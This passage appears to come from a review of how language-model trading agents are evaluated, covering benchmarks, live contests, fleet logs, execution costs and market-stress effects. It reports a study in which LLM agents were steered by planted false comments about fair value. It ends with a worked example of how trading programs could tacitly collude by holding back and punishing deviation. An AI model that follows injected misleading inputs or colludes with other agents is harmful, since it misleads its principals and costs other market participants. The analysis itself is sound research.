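KTD-Fin, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, comes closest to testing leading models without hindsight. It tests ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on data from January 2024 to April 2026 for 300 large Chinese companies whose identities are hidden. Five models beat the index, which returned 37%. Qwen3.6-Plus did best, returning 85%.

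Again, the extra return came mostly from exposure to the market and to investing styles. In a breakdown of results averaged across runs, Qwen3.6-Plus earned 41.8 points from the market and 29.2 from styles such as recent winners, and lost 0.7 points on stock selection. Nine of the ten models had negative alpha from stock selection. The exception, Claude Opus 4.7, gained 0.2 points from stock selection over more than two years.

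The four models with the worst selection also traded the most, at 73 to 101 times their capital per year. If those figures count both purchases and sales, a model at the upper end would pay about 10% of its capital a year in charges at KTD-Fin's rates.

KTD-Fin gave its agents only prices and volumes, so it does not test whether a leading model can profit from news. Its results may not apply to other markets either, since *LiveTradeBench (2025)* reports that success in one market did not carry over to others.

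| Benchmark | Models | Protection against memory | News | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Small and mid-size, 2026 | Blind and named runs, memory test | Yes, by publication time | No significant alpha in 91 runs |
| FinSABER | GPT-4o family | None | Yes | No significant alpha over two decades |
| StockBench | Leading models of 2025 | Main test after the cutoff | Yes | 8 of 13 narrowly beat buy and hold, before costs |
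| KTD-Fin | Leading models of spring 2026 | Hidden names and dates | No | Five of ten beat the index, best selection alpha +0.2 points |

There is some evidence that language models can extract a useful signal from news. Wang cites Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found that GPT's scores for headlines published after its training cutoff predicted later price moves, more strongly for small companies. Such a signal may not be enough to make an agent profitable, but all four benchmarks rely mainly on large companies, whose prices probably adjust to news fastest. The benchmarks also don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, so it is still unknown whether those models have an edge.

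### How simulated fills change a ranking

Even when agents have no hindsight, a benchmark's assumptions about how trades are executed can change which agent ranks first. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) ran five language models and seven conventional strategies on the same artificial price paths. In the easiest setting, every order filled at once and in full, close to the closing price. A more realistic setting added a delay, a small price impact and the chance that an order would fill only partly or not at all.

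Xue compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of strategies keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs switch as keep it. Tau was 0.82 in calm markets and 0.21 in volatile ones. The twelve strategies form 66 pairs. Ignoring ties, about 6 pairs switched order in calm markets and 26 in volatile ones. The language model GLM-5 rose from sixth place to first, while a conventional strategy that balances risk between assets fell from first to sixth.

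This doesn't show that GLM-5 trades better, because the confidence intervals for the two tau values overlap and the test had only two assets and twelve decisions per run. Sharpe ratios based on twelve returns are unstable, but rankings by total return were more stable, with a tau of 0.70 in volatile markets. With ten assets instead of two, agreement between the Sharpe rankings in volatile markets rose from 0.24 to 0.85 for a fixed group of 11 strategies.

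The study supports the modest precaution of repeating any short test under several fill assumptions and distrusting the result if the winner changes. A strategy may also not be worth trading once costs are included. Xu and colleagues cite a rerun of TradingAgents, another multi-agent system, in which costs reduced the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22, but the published details are too sparse to check the calculation.

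### A procedure for testing an agent

Suppose the managers of the imaginary fund want a language-model trading agent to choose individual shares. They could test it as follows.

1. As with any final sample, fix the settings first. Here they include the model version, the prompt and the list of eligible companies, which should cover every company that qualified at the start of the test period, even those that later failed.

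2. Hide names and dates, and run the agent through several past regimes, including a crash. Repeat the runs with real names and ask the model directly what it remembers. If the named runs pick better shares, memory is a likely reason.

3. Report results from after the training cutoff separately. This period will usually be short and may contain no crisis, so good results there add to the longer blind test but can't replace it. Trading at live prices, the subject of the next section, extends it one day at a time.

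4. Release each headline to the agent at the minute of its publication, and fill orders at the next price it could have traded at. Then check for leaks. Wang replays the agent's recorded answers in a market where everything after a chosen day is random. If any earlier prompt changes, information from the future has leaked into it. The chosen day must be one on which the agent makes a decision. With fixed days, the check missed every one-day leak that Wang planted in the 2026 runs, but with decision days it caught all 48 planted leaks across the three periods.

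5. Run several seeds. In Wang's study, two runs that differed only in the seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points if the results are normally distributed. Three runs per model are then enough to detect a gap of 8.7 points, the distance between the best and worst models in 2026. Detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 19 runs per model. Extra seeds only average out the randomness in the agent's behaviour, because every run still trades the same market.

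6. Report exposure and alpha along with the return, and compare each trade with random choices from the same industry. With a standard error of 7.2% after one year, it would take about 23 years to distinguish an alpha of 3% a year from zero. Hundreds of individual trades can reveal poor stock picking much sooner.

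## Measuring what adaptive trading earns at live prices

Trading at live prices removes hindsight, because neither the designer nor the model can know tomorrow's prices. Luck can still affect the results. A designer can backtest 2022 twenty times with different seeds, but as Wang points out, a live test covers each day only once, and next year's models can't trade live on the days that decided this year's ranking. A profit figure alone also doesn't show an owner what a system has contributed.

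### Three kinds of gain

An adaptive system can help its owner by forecasting better, trading at lower cost or keeping risk steadier. The account balance combines these effects with market movements, so each effect needs its own comparison.

Better forecasts show up as alpha, so adaptive trading's return should be compared, after costs, with that of a portfolio that had the same exposures. An extra 1% a year would be worth $2 million a year to the imaginary fund. But if the part of its return that exposures don't explain has a volatility of 5% a year, it would take 100 years of returns for that gain to reach two standard errors ((2 × 5 ÷ 1)²).

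To compare execution, the fund should randomly assign similar orders to the old and new methods, then compare the fill prices with the market price at the time of each decision. Without random assignment, traders tend to give the difficult orders to whichever method they trust more.

The right way to test whether adaptive trading makes risk steadier is to compare it with a fixed position that has the same average exposure, over a period that includes a serious fall. Any system that holds half as much will have a smaller drawdown, so matching average exposure helps show whether the system held less at the right times.

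### Two fleets of agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in covering thousands of language-model trading agents for weeks at a time. The researchers' own company, DX Research Group, built the two systems they analyzed. This gave them complete logs and an interest in the outcome, although the results are not flattering.

The first fleet traded from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Users funded 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency, and a Qwen3-235B agent ran each one. The agents could buy and sell 12 memecoins (tokens that trade mostly on jokes and fashion), and the organizers periodically eliminated the weakest coin. Each trade cost 2.3%, so fees alone would halve an account after about 15 complete purchases and sales.

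Only 16% of the accounts made money. The median "true return" was 0.49, which seems to mean that a typical account lost about half its value. Yet users together withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so the larger accounts must have done much better or hardly traded.

The accounts were also far from independent. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same coin within one hour. Because they all used one model and similar prompts in such an artificial market, their results provide little evidence about what agents could earn elsewhere.

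The second fleet is more informative about volatility. From June to August 2026, about 100 agents at a time traded *perpetual futures* (futures with no expiry date) on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. Most traded $10,000 paper accounts at live prices, though a few users traded real money. Users set five sliders, including risk tolerance and trading frequency, and could add a strategy in their own words.

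Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal bands by the market's volatility over the 24 hours before each trade. In a *liquidation*, the exchange closes a position by force because losses have used up nearly all its collateral.

| Volatility band | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidations | Median return (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
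| 1 (calmest) | 0.31% | 5× | $3,500 | 0.7% | −10.6 |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5× | $4,000 | 2.2% | −34.3 |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5× | $5,000 | 4.6% | −44.5 |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5× | $5,140 | 3.9% | −49.0 |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5× | $5,405 | 3.6% | −54.9 |
| 6 (wildest) | 1.75% | 5× | $5,000 | 4.3% | −98.2 |

At a leverage of 5, a 20% move against the position uses up the collateral. That is about 13 times a typical day's move in the least volatile band, but 2.3 times in the most volatile. Plain volatility scaling would have cut leverage from 5 to about 0.9 in the most volatile band. The agents kept leverage the same and, if anything, took larger positions in more volatile coins.

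In the calmest band, the median loss was about the same as the fees for one purchase and sale (11 basis points), and in the most volatile band it was nine times as large. Barton and colleagues blame position sizes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the median return still fell from −8.5 to −53.6 basis points without the liquidations. When they simulated the same entries with fixed exit rules, the results barely changed with volatility. This suggests that the timing of the agents' exits also contributed to the larger losses.

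### Where the liquidations came from

Liquidations were most frequent in the third band, so volatility alone doesn't predict them well. The users' settings predict them much better. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that bought recent winners and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum. These agents held about 11% of all positions. Roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of other agents' positions. None of the 411 positions held by agents with the same strategy but a lower frequency setting ended in liquidation.

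The pattern is strong, but users chose their own settings. Someone who asks for constant trading in rising coins may also ask for more leverage, so turning down the frequency slider might not have prevented all those liquidations.

Barton and colleagues also tried to make the agents more careful. A new prompt required each agent to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation and to state that distance before trading. The agents did so in only 45% of cases, and their position sizes were no different when they did. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, against 1.2% for the rest. Stating the distance clearly didn't restrain the agents, but it probably didn't cause the extra liquidations either, since agents may have been more likely to state it when planning a risky trade.

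In a simulation on the same positions, a fixed exit rule that closed each one after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result by 39 basis points (confidence interval 21 to 57). About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules tested made the fleet profitable.

Other research suggests that instructions about risk can work. Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) describes a game in which models saw a newspaper front page a day early, with market moves blacked out, and bet on US shares and bonds. The game used days from 2008 to 2022, which the models may remember, so their success at guessing direction is weak evidence. Their bet sizes are more revealing. A high-reasoning version of Gemini earned an average of 8.3% per round, with a standard deviation of 53.3%, and still lost 47% of its money.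 The reason is a standard approximation:

compound return ≈ average return − variance ÷ 2

For Gemini, this gives 8.3% − 14.2%, or about −6% per round. Elm Wealth, an investment firm, then had the model read the firm's book on bet sizing. Gemini's average bet on shares fell from 14.6 times its capital to 3.3 times, and it finished with a 30% gain. Its guesses about direction improved only slightly.

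The two results may be compatible. Elm Wealth's models could choose their own leverage, while leverage in the DX fleet mostly followed the user's risk slider or written instructions. Asking an agent to think about risk can't help much if the user has already set its leverage.

### How the fleet compared with people

In the four days to 15 August, Barton and colleagues' agents made money on 41% of their 353 completed trades, while a sample of private traders on the same exchange made money on 50% of 16,009. The 9-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors after correcting for the fact that trades made on the same day depend on the same market moves. Treating the trades as independent would give 3.4 standard errors, but Barton and colleagues estimate that doing so makes confidence intervals about 2.5 times too narrow.

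The private traders came from a leaderboard, which may leave out people who had already lost everything. But the agents traded only on paper, and real accounts would probably have done worse. The agents' orders filled at the current market price with no slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price a trader gets), and the agents paid none of the regular funding charges on perpetual futures. The simulator also liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have.

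The fleet's total loss is therefore better evidence than the win rate. From 8 June to 26 July, the agents lost $217,000 at a common fee rate. They would have lost $148,000 without fees, so fees account for about a third of the loss.

A stronger model might not have changed this. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with three leading models of mid-2026 and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of repeated situations, compared with 90% or more for the two Qwen models, but it cost about 25 times as much to run as Qwen3.7-plus. But the situations came from only seven days. The models also had to use prompts written for the existing system, so the test can't show what a stronger model would do if it could gather its own information.

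### What live contests can show

Most other live results come from contests between models. The *AI-Trader* benchmark (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the same tools and let them search for news themselves. The models traded US and Chinese shares from 1 October to 7 November 2025, and cryptocurrencies for the first two weeks of November.

Language models might have an advantage in trading because they can react to news. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened "massive tariffs" on Chinese goods, and the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%. DeepSeek's agent found the news, cut its technology holdings from about 99% of the portfolio to 70% and avoided part of the fall. Two weeks later, the same model relied on a single article about a slow rise in Chinese shares, held defensive companies and missed a rally. Fan and colleagues picked both cases after the fact, so the cases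 show that an agent can react to news but not that it usually reacts well.

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its first season, from 18 October to early November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency futures with $10,000 of real money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reported that four lost money, including ChatGPT, which lost 63%. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest, reported that Qwen3-Max won with a gain of 22%.

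In a newer contest, ten models with $100,000 each traded currencies, precious metals and a share index. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports the results of the contest's first six weeks.

| Contest | Best model | Worst model | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, US shares | MiniMax-M2, +9.6% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.1% | +1.9% |
| Fan and colleagues, Chinese shares | MiniMax-M2, +1.3% | Qwen3-Max, −3.9% | +1.7% |
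| Fan and colleagues, cryptocurrencies | DeepSeek V3.1, −12.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, −18.6% | −14.3% |
| Alpha Arena, first season | Qwen3-Max, +22.3% | GPT-5, −62.7% | None |
| HKU Business School | Qwen, +9.9% | DeepSeek, −15.1% | None |

The winners' margins are less impressive given how much returns vary by chance. MiniMax-M2's US portfolio had a volatility of 25% a year, so its return over 28 trading days has a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points. Its 9.6% gain is barely more than one standard error from zero. The gap between the agent and the index is less noisy, because both held many of the same shares. But MiniMax-M2 was also the best of six agents. If six agents had no skill and their results were independent, the best would on average finish about 1.3 standard deviations above the group's mean.

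*Zero alpha* (2025) compared Alpha Arena's results with simulated random trades in the same coins with similar leverage. Halfway through the contest, two models had more than doubled their money. A random trader did as well as the leader about 10% of the time, so the chance that at least one of six independent random traders would do so is about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). The real contestants were less independent, which lowers that figure, but the leader's gain was still not strong evidence of skill. Within about a week, one of the two models had lost most of its gain and the other nearly all of it.

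Rankings don't carry over from one contest to another either. Qwen3-Max won Alpha Arena but, over roughly the same weeks, came fifth of six in Fan and colleagues' US test and last in their Chinese one. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents earn excess returns more easily in highly liquid markets than in China, but five weeks in each market is too short to establish that.

Trading less may help, but it doesn't guarantee success. In a two-week Alpha Arena contest with synthetic versions of US technology shares, eight models each traded under four sets of rules. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the combined portfolio lost about a third of its money, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026), which republished a Bloomberg article. Grok 4.20 had the best result and made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. But in the HKU contest, the least active model made about 200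 trades and was not among the top three.

Results from many contests are more informative than the success of any one winner. ThinkAdvisor reports that the Flat Circle blog tracked 11 of these contests. Each had at least one profitable model, as one would expect from luck, but the median model made money in only two. This is reasonable evidence that general-purpose models with simple prompts lost money in the markets of 2025 and early 2026. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, since most of the models have stronger successors.

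An owner who can't wait years for a clear return can at least check how an agent reaches its decisions. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports, orders and account records at 1,070 points during live trading in Chinese shares. At least one check failed at 73% of these points, most often because the agent lacked enough evidence for its decision. The failure rate ranged from 52% for the best model to 91% for the worst. This kind of audit can reveal a badly run agent within weeks, though sound reasons don't guarantee a profit.

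### Funds that follow rules and funds that don't

Hedge funds have much longer records than any language-model agent. *Systematic* funds follow rules with little or no daily intervention, while managers of *discretionary* funds decide each trade themselves. Comparing the two groups is only a rough guide to adaptive systems, because some systematic funds use rules that never change, and discretionary managers often use models too.

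The standard historical study is Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017), in *Man vs. Machine*. From 1996 to 2014, the two groups performed similarly after adjustment for risk, which Harvey and colleagues take as evidence against investors who avoid systematic funds on principle. The averages hide a difference between strategies, however. LeCompte, in *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?*, gives the alphas after fees for the 9,137 funds in the study:

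| | Systematic | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Macro funds (which trade currencies, bonds, commodities and share indexes) | 4.9% a year | 1.6% a year |
| Equity funds | 1.1% a year | 1.2% a year |

A 3.3-point gap among macro funds is large. Since 2005, Harvey has advised Man Group, which runs systematic funds, so the study isn't fully independent. Its data also end before most funds had adopted modern machine learning, and long before language models.

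Returns in the volatile autumn of 2026 depended heavily on the type of strategy. Institutional Investor's *Systematic Hedge Funds Deliver Near-Record Returns in September* reported strong gains for quantitative and managed-futures funds. Managed-futures funds mostly follow trends and can profit from any rise or decline that lasts long enough. Hedge funds as a whole were roughly flat that month, while US government bonds lost 2.2%.

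In October, funds that try to be independent of the share market lost 2.5%, their worst October on record, compared with a 0.9% loss for the S&P 500 (*Institutional Investor's "Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October"*). Not all these funds are systematic, but by late November Hedgeweek reported that sharp swings in share prices were hurting systematic strategies too. Whether systematic funds do better in a crisis depends partly on how prices move, because a trend follower can do well in a steady decline and badly in a market that keeps reversing, even if both have the same volatility.

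JPMorgan reported that eight AI agents beat both a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds and the bank's own rule-based model, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026). This is the bank's own claim, based on a backtest rather than trading at live prices.

### What better execution can save

A fund can't save more on execution than it now pays. If the imaginary fund trades 4.9 times its capital a year, as the simplest volatility forecast required in an earlier test, it trades $980 million. At the normal cost of 2.1 basis points, those trades cost about $206,000, or 0.1% of its capital. A machine-learning program that halved the cost would add only 0.05 percentage points to the fund's annual return.

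The saving matters much more to a fund that trades often or in expensive markets. The XGBoost version in the same test traded about five times as much, and cutting its costs from 0.25% to 0.10% per trade would have raised its Sharpe ratio from 0.18 to 0.55, a gain that few improvements in forecasting can match.

Even a real saving is hard to measure. When daily volatility is 1%, the market typically moves by about 0.28% in half an hour, which is 28 times a saving of one basis point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that saving, a firm would need about 12,000 orders for each method, or nine times as many when daily volatility is 3%. The firm can reduce the noise by splitting each order in half and trading one half with each method at the same time, but then each half affects the other's price.

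Large banks and brokers have enough orders to run such tests. But they also sell the algorithms, so outsiders can't judge an advertised saving unless the seller discloses what the new method was compared with, how orders were assigned and how many there were. A common way to exaggerate the saving, not always deliberately, is to compare a new program with a poor older one. The imaginary fund should compare its program with a fixed schedule of equal-sized trades, which costs almost nothing to build.

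### What the public record leaves out

Public results come from a self-selected group of systems, because hedge funds usually choose whether to report to a database. Failing funds often stop reporting before their worst losses, which creates *survivorship bias*. Very successful funds may not report because they don't need new investors.

Suppose 100 funds have an average return of 4%. Ten of them fail and lose 40% each, so the other 90 must average 8.9%. If a database omits only the failed funds, it shows an average of 8.9% instead of 4%. If the five best funds, which earned 40% each, also keep their results private, it shows 7.1%. The database still overstates the average return, and it also leaves out the best results.

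Contests are selective in the opposite way, because they mostly test general-purpose models with public data and a standard prompt. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same agents should perform better inside a leading hedge fund, with its private research and better execution. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, said that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need elaborate supporting software. Azhang has a commercial reason to make this claim, since Nof1 plans to sell a system for building trading agents, but the results of Nof1's own contests are consistent with it.

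The owner of a profitable strategy also has good reason to keep it secret, because competitors who copy it will compete away the profit. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no trading bot with a lasting edge, but wrote that once such strategies start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while" (ThinkAdvisor).

Public evidence may therefore understate what the best private systems can do. It is still the best guide for someone building an agent from a public model and public data, as most of the contestants did. A seller who cites secrecy as the reason for having no results gives a buyer no evidence either way, because secrecy hides failures as well as successes. A buyer can ask for audited returns under a confidentiality agreement, including returns from accounts the seller has since closed.

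## Measuring the effect on liquidity and prices in stressed markets

A fund's results don't show what its trading costs other people. If a fund sells $60 million of futures one minute before a pension fund has to sell, the pension fund gets a lower price, and that loss appears only in the pension fund's accounts. Trading can also help others, as when a program keeps buying during a fall and saves money for everyone who has to sell. Researchers have measured such effects for fast trading algorithms since the 2000s, but for AI agents they still rely mostly on simulations.

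### Spread, depth, price impact and the speed of news

Suppose the best offer to buy a share is $99.98 and the best offer to sell is $100.02. The spread is 4 cents, and an investor who buys pays 2 cents more than the midpoint of $100. If the midpoint is $100.015 five minutes later, 1.5 of those 2 cents are *price impact*, the amount the price moved in the direction of the trade. The market maker keeps the other 0.5 cents. Spreads can therefore narrow because market makers accept a smaller margin or because they lose less to traders who know more than they do.

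The spread measures the cost of a small trade, while depth matters more for a large one. If market makers offer only 100 shares at $100.02, a buy order for 10,000 shares will mostly fill at worse prices.

To measure how fast prices adjust to news, researchers compare the price shortly after an announcement with the price some time later. If a share falls from $100 to $98.50 in the first minute and eventually settles at $98, 75% of the adjustment happened in that minute. If it first drops to $95 and then recovers to $98, the market overreacted, and anyone who sold at $95 lost $3 a share to the buyer. The measure is least reliable in a crisis, when it matters most, because the later price may be wrong too.

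### What automated quoting did in ordinary markets

The standard historical study is *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011). In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to update its published quotes automatically whenever the order book changed, which gave algorithms fresher information. Clerks had previously updated the quotes by hand. The exchange switched shares over in stages between January and May, so Hendershott and colleagues could compare shares that had switched with those that had not. They measured algorithmic trading by the number of electronic messages relative to trading volume.

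For large companies, more algorithmic trading led to narrower spreads. The price impact of trades fell because algorithms updated their quotes when news arrived, before better-informed traders could exploit the old prices. Market makers' margins rose for a while, even though spreads narrowed. For small companies, the effects were unclear.

The staggered switch makes this much better evidence than comparing years with more algorithmic trading to years with less. But share prices were mostly rising in the period studied, and Hendershott and colleagues left open whether algorithms help as much in turbulent or falling markets.

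### Why good averages can hide bad minutes

In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues used Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009 that distinguished high-frequency trading firms, which hold positions very briefly, from other traders. For the shares of 40 large companies, they selected the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second price moves, about 45,000 in all.

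Brogaard and colleagues found that when one share jumped or plunged, high-frequency trading firms on average traded against the move, which steadied the price. When several shares moved sharply at once, the same firms took more liquidity than they supplied. The researchers found little evidence that the firms had caused the extreme moves.

Risk limits can explain why firms buy when one share falls but not when many fall together. A firm with a $10 million limit on its positions can easily buy $1 million of one falling share. If twenty shares fall together, buying $1 million of each would take it to twice its limit, so it stops buying or starts to sell. Market makers also find it harder in a crisis to tell whether a seller is forced to sell or has information they lack, and most have no duty to keep trading.

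Such episodes barely affect averages. Suppose automation makes trading 1 basis point cheaper in 99.9% of minutes and 100 basis points more expensive in the other 0.1%. The average minute is still about 0.9 basis points cheaper. But if trading volume is ten times higher in each bad minute than in a normal one, the average saving per dollar traded falls to roughly zero. Automation then benefits people who can wait at the expense of those who have to sell in a bad minute. Studies of market stress therefore need to weight their results by volume and report the worst minutes separately.

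The best-documented brief episode of market stress is the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, when S&P 500 futures fell about 5% and recovered most of the loss in a little over half an hour. According to the US market regulators' joint report that year, a fund was using a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

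In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records that identified the account behind every futures trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. As prices fell, these accounts traded as they did on any other day, buying at first and then selling after their holdings reached a few thousand contracts. Those holdings were far too small to absorb the program's 75,000 contracts.

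The fast traders also sold contracts to one another, which raised the volume without adding any lasting buyers. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program's target rose from 900 to 2,700. The program simply adjusted its target to volume, which was the wrong measure because high volume did not mean that the market could absorb more contracts. The price began to recover after the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

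### What the data from 2025 and 2026 add

Trading S&P 500 futures became much more expensive during the tariff shock of April 2025, but CME Group reports that market makers kept refilling the order book. Fleming's data for the five-year US government bond are also reassuring, because the relationship between price impact and volatility seen since 2005 still held in 2025. If automation had made bond liquidity more fragile over those twenty years, trades should now move prices more at the same level of volatility. But weekly averages could easily miss a two-minute withdrawal of liquidity.

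In autumn 2026, the Bank of England found that the gap between buying and selling prices for UK government bonds stayed within historical norms, although bond yields were near two-decade highs in several countries. Trouble in French bonds hardly spread to other markets.

*Frenemies at the gates* (Jackson, 2026), a Bank of England speech, describes the growing importance of principal trading firms, electronic market makers that trade with their own money. The calm spreads of 2026 therefore partly reflect these firms' trading. But the public figures don't separate out orders from learning systems or language models, so none of these data measure the effect of AI.

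### How selling can feed on itself

Volatility-controlled funds can turn one price fall into several. Suppose a group of them holds $200 billion of shares, and all use the 0.94 average described earlier to forecast daily volatility, which currently gives 1%. Bad news then lowers the market by 3%.

1. The variance forecast rises to 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 9 = 1.48, which raises the volatility forecast to about 1.22%.
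2. The funds cut their positions to 1/1.22 of their former size, which means selling about $36 billion the next day.
3. Their selling lowers the price again, by an amount that depends on market depth.
4. That fall enters the next forecast, and the funds recalculate their positions.

The next forecast is a weighted average of the old variance and the latest squared return, so it rises only if the latest move was bigger than the old forecast. The funds therefore sell a second time only if their own selling has moved the market by more than 1.22%.

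The rule of thumb from the first section gives a rough idea of whether it would. With the volume and volatility of the week of 7 April 2025, selling $36 billion would lower the price by about 0.7%, or 0.2% for each $10 billion. The table adds up the daily falls, including the original 3%, until the funds stop selling. In the last column, half the money follows the slower 250-day window.

| Price fall per $10 billion sold | All funds use the 0.94 average | Half use a 250-day window |
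|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (roughly April 2025) | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 1.0% | 10.3% | 5.3% |

In a market like that of April 2025, the funds sell once and the loop ends. If the market is five times thinner, they sell on three days in a row and the total fall nearly triples. If half the money then follows a slower rule, the total fall is roughly halved, even though the slower rule forecasts volatility less well. A rule that works well for one fund can therefore deepen the fall if every fund adopts it.

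The example leaves out a lot. Bargain hunters would buy some of the shares, which has the same effect as a deeper market. But depth usually shrinks as prices fall, and leveraged funds may have to sell more than the formula requires. The rule of thumb also comes from orders of about $55 million, and the sale in this example is over 600 times larger.

Real selling can also be slower. Volatility-control funds reportedly sold $400 billion in October and November 2026, or around $13 billion a trading day. That is about 2% of daily volume in S&P 500 futures in the week of 7 April 2025. Investors repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' earnings during those two months of selling, so the totals can't be used to work out how much of the fall the funds caused.

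Similar positions are easier to observe than their effects on liquidity and prices. The Bank of England reports that leveraged hedge funds pursue similar strategies in many countries' government bond markets, and warns that forced selling by these funds could amplify price moves during severe market stress.

### A market full of language models

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked what would happen if language models did much of the trading. Their simulated market has one asset, whose fair value starts at $100, jumps to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and drops to $90 after two thirds. In each run, copies of one language model trade alongside noise traders, which buy and sell at random. Each round, the price moves by:

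price change = δ × (shares bought − shares sold) ÷ number of traders

A high δ means a thin market. The language models receive recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate signal of fair value.

In tests of three language models, the price stayed closer to fair value as each model replaced noise traders. With no noise traders left, the average gap between price and fair value was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that traded more in response to a gap had smaller average gaps. Sonnet, the most capable of the three on general benchmarks, traded most cautiously and had the largest gap.

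The experiment gave the models a good estimate of fair value, which no real trader has, so it mostly tested whether they would buy an asset when told it was cheap. The simulated market maker also quoted a fixed spread of 0.5% in every round. Real market makers widen their spreads or leave in a crisis, so the experiment provides evidence about price efficiency but almost none about liquidity.

The added risk appeared when the models all received false information. In a second experiment, every agent received eight comments each round, all claiming that the fair-value signal was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. The more language models there were, the further the price moved from fair value. In markets without noise traders, the average gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders.

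When agents were given vague and mixed comments for comparison, every order moved the price towards fair value. With the false comments, 68% of Gemini's orders did so, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. An agent that fully accepted a 30% correction would value a $120 share at $84 and sell it at $100, and a thousand agents given the same comments would make the same mistake.

Volatility rose with the share of language models even when the comments were harmless. Part of this rise is unavoidable, because a price that follows fair value has to jump when fair value jumps. A regulator who looked only at volatility would count some of this improvement in price accuracy as harm.

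Ross and colleagues explain the danger with a formula for the average error of N traders, where σ² is the variance of one trader's error and ρ is the average correlation between traders' errors:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

The variance of AI traders' average error has two parts. The part from independent errors shrinks as more traders join, but the part from shared errors stays the same and sets a floor. To estimate this floor, researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's decisions that the gap between price and value did not explain. A single model's error variance was 0.021, and the floor was 0.010. With 100 traders, the variance of the average error would be 0.0101, about 48 times the 0.00021 that independent errors would produce.

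The review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (September 2026) argues that a market can produce sensible prices even when its traders are individually naive, as long as their errors are independent. Traders who run the same model or learned from similar data may make correlated errors.

More capable models had more strongly correlated errors, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. If that is right, a fund can't avoid sharing other funds' errors by buying a leading model from another company. The evidence is still thin, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The market simulations also did not test the suggestion in the paper's title that a population of stronger models is more dangerous than one of weaker models.

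In this study, agents add risk when they share errors, draw on the same source of false information, and are numerous enough for their orders to dominate the market. The formula for price changes suggests a fourth condition, a thin market. People can produce the same result without AI. On 7 April 2025, US shares jumped within minutes on a false report that the government would pause its tariffs, then fell back after the White House denied it.

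In the cryptocurrency fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, live language-model agents crowded into one trade. But every account ran the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how common such herding would be among competing firms.

Ross and colleagues also cite the flash crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules moving together. The account records that Kirilenko and colleagues analyzed only partly fit that description, because the selling pressure came from one very large seller and the fast traders were behaving as usual.

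### How trading programs could learn to collude

Agents that share an error can harm a market by trading too much in one direction or by trading too little. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and the price rises by 50 cents for every thousand shares they buy. For simplicity, all their orders fill at the final price.

| | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
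| Both compete | 6,667 each | $106.67 | $22,200 each |
| Both hold back | 5,000 each | $105.00 | $25,000 each |
| One breaks ranks | 7,500 and 5,000 | $106.25 | $28,100 and $18,800 |

Both traders earn more by holding back than by competing, but either could earn an extra $3,100 by competing for one round while the other holds back. If the other then competes for the next two rounds, the trader who competed first loses about $5,600 compared with holding back, so deviating is unprofitable. When both hold back, the price reflects only half of what they know, instead of two thirds when they compete.

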